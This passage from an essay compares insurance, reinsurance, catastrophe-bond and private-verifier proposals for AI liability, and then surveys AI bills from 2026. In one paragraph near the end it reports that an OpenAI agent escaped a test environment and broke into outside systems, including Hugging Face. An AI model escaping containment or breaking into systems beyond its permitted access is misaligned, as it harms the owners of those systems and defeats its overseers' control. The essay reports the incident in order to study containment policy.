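The size of the policy matters too. If the mutual covered only Trout's minimum of $2 billion, each member would owe $300 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's revenue. Victims would have to seek the other $18 billion from the developer responsible.

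### Pools for businesses that sell or use AI

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes insurance pools, modelled on the P and I clubs, for companies that sell or use AI agents. Finance, health care and employment would each have a pool. Larger companies would have to join, for example any organisation that uses AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. A pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover losses above that.

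Victims would claim from a pool without proving fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member that had broken its rules, such as a hospital that skipped a required human check. Members with good safeguards would pay less, and the pool could suspend cover for those with poor ones.

This plan partly meets all four conditions for ordinary business uses of AI, but it would not govern how a frontier developer trains a model or protects it from theft. The pools could also suffer many losses at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. Afroze relies on reinsurers to cover the largest losses, but they would have the same problem.

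### Federal reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses, and the federal government would back reinsurance for catastrophes. Unlike reactor operators, developers would share the smaller losses but not the largest, so each would have less reason to worry about a catastrophe at a rival.

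Cheap federal cover could make developers less careful. Trout and colleagues call the US government's terrorism reinsurance a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. To limit this risk, Stetler proposes setting eligibility criteria and revising them as AI changes. Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand security measures or premiums in return for its support. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests, which no private evaluator could produce. Officials would then do much of the checking themselves, which would make the plan closer to public regulation.

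Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors' money instead. Under the plan in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined disaster occurred, they would lose some or all of their money. The payout could be triggered by a court award, but this accurate method would be slow. A measurable event, such as an AI seizing more than a set amount of resources, would be a faster trigger but harder to define.

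The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that, making the coupon 10 to 14 per cent. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover. An independent index of safety practices would help set each developer's coupon.

Bond investors would share the losses, but they would depend on the index for outside checks and could not directly make a developer change its conduct. The coupon is also too small to influence a developer much. If a poor safety score raised it from 10 to 14 per cent on $100 million of cover, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year.

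Trout and colleagues also object that someone would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk. AI Frontiers proposes starting with small bonds while the index improves, and argues that if nobody wanted a bond, that would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time.

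### Licensed private verifiers

Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", governments would set safety goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to pay these regulators to oversee them. According to Weil, Dean Ball developed a related version, which Fathom, a nonprofit, turned into model legislation. Supporters call the private bodies independent verification organisations, and expect them to understand AI better than legislators do and to keep up with it more easily.

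Such a verifier could give insurers and customers the outside check they lack. If developers needed its approval to sell a model, it could also keep them out of the market. But it would not have to pay for an accident, and a developer rejected by one verifier could try another.

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, as the sellers of securities chose credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, so lenient verifiers would win more business. The government could take away their licences, but it would need expertise to know when to do so, and the reason for using verifiers was that the government lacked that expertise.

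Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, replies that verifiers would work under a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans forbid verifiers' staff to work for the companies they verify or own shares in them. (Fathom funded his research.) These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still want the developer to hire it again. A regulator could avoid this conflict by assigning verifiers to developers, as researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat.

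Weil would rather have insurers do the verifying, since they would pay for their own mistakes and could hire the same experts. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the tester of electrical products that supporters of private verifiers often cite, had the backing of fire insurers while it was earning its reputation. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. He argues that this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, whereas AI may harm people who never chose to use it.

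Frontier AI may have little need for a market of verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private verifiers.

### The four measures in the CSIS paper

Three of Allen's four recommendations aim mainly to give insurers better information:

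1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily, as pilots report near misses to NASA, but Congress would make them report severe ones.
2. State insurance regulators would agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, and set a date by which insurers must say whether each kind of policy covers AI.
3. Congress would prepare a layered backstop like Price-Anderson, but wait for loss data before setting its terms.
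4. Governments would license verifiers and help the industry agree on standards.

Allen uses W. R. Berkley's exclusion to show why wording matters. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a lawyer mentions AI in the lawsuit.

The database and verifiers would make compliance easier to check, and the industry layer of the backstop would make developers share losses. But CSIS does not recommend requiring developers to buy insurance, so an insurer's refusal to cover a developer would still put little pressure on it.

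Other experts think the market needs less help. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some AI liability and specialised cover should grow as cyber insurance did. Allen answers that his measures would help that market develop sooner, and that if the optimists are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. This argument overlooks the moral hazard a guarantee can create before anyone claims on it.

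He also argues that reports of AI incidents would be little use to attackers. This is convincing for a report about a chatbot that invents a medical code, but less so for one about an agent that escapes a secure test.

### Public regulation, and losses nobody could pay

If insurers seem to have AI under control, governments may put off building their own expertise. Trout acknowledges this danger but thinks private and public rules can support each other. Firms may follow private rules more readily if they expect the government to step in when they don't, and public rules can build on what insurers learn. Car insurers, for example, lobbied for laws that required airbags.

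One advantage, according to Weil, is that a government could oversee insurers without knowing much about AI. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. But a government that relied on this arrangement for years would be poorly prepared for the risks that insurers leave out, and Weil wants public oversight of those risks.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, and even a much smaller catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Weil notes that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. An insurer with a $2 billion coverage limit loses the same amount whether an accident does $2 billion of harm or ends civilisation, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent the worse outcome.

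Weil replies that many of the same precautions prevent both. Better protection against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An insurer that covered such break-ins would want better containment, which would also help against a more dangerous model. The overlap is smaller for the decision whether to build such a model at all, because an insurer would have little reason to object if the model seemed unlikely to cause ordinary claims.

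### Laws and bills in late 2026

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but the governor vetoed it, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount. The state's 2025 transparency law left out that liability, a change its sponsor summed up as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers that break the law's disclosure rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about 11 minutes at its May rate.

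Other states have done more to encourage or require outside audits. The table combines details from CSIS and Weil with Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Law or bill | Status | Liability and outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026; pilot starts in July 2027 | Licenses up to five verifiers; companies that choose to use them gain evidence for civil cases |
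| Illinois and New York laws | Enacted | Require audits of frontier developers, but do not license the auditors |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Courts would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the harms the verifier checked |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026, later revised | As introduced, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers |
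| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Ohio's presumption could weaken private enforcement. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier. If victims seldom won, the developer's insurer would have less to lose and less reason to inspect. California also considered a liability shield for certified developers, but Weil reports that the bill failed this session.

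Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after publishing a longer draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Fathom's chief executive welcomed the Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The earlier draft would have required frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited every six months. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft harmful on balance because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Transformer reports that none of the three major proposals before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

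An insurance mandate does not seem imminent. Weil wrote in July that Congress could link verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which implies that the bill did not already do so. The SAFE AI Act may create new liability first, which would give developers more reason to buy insurance. But that draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
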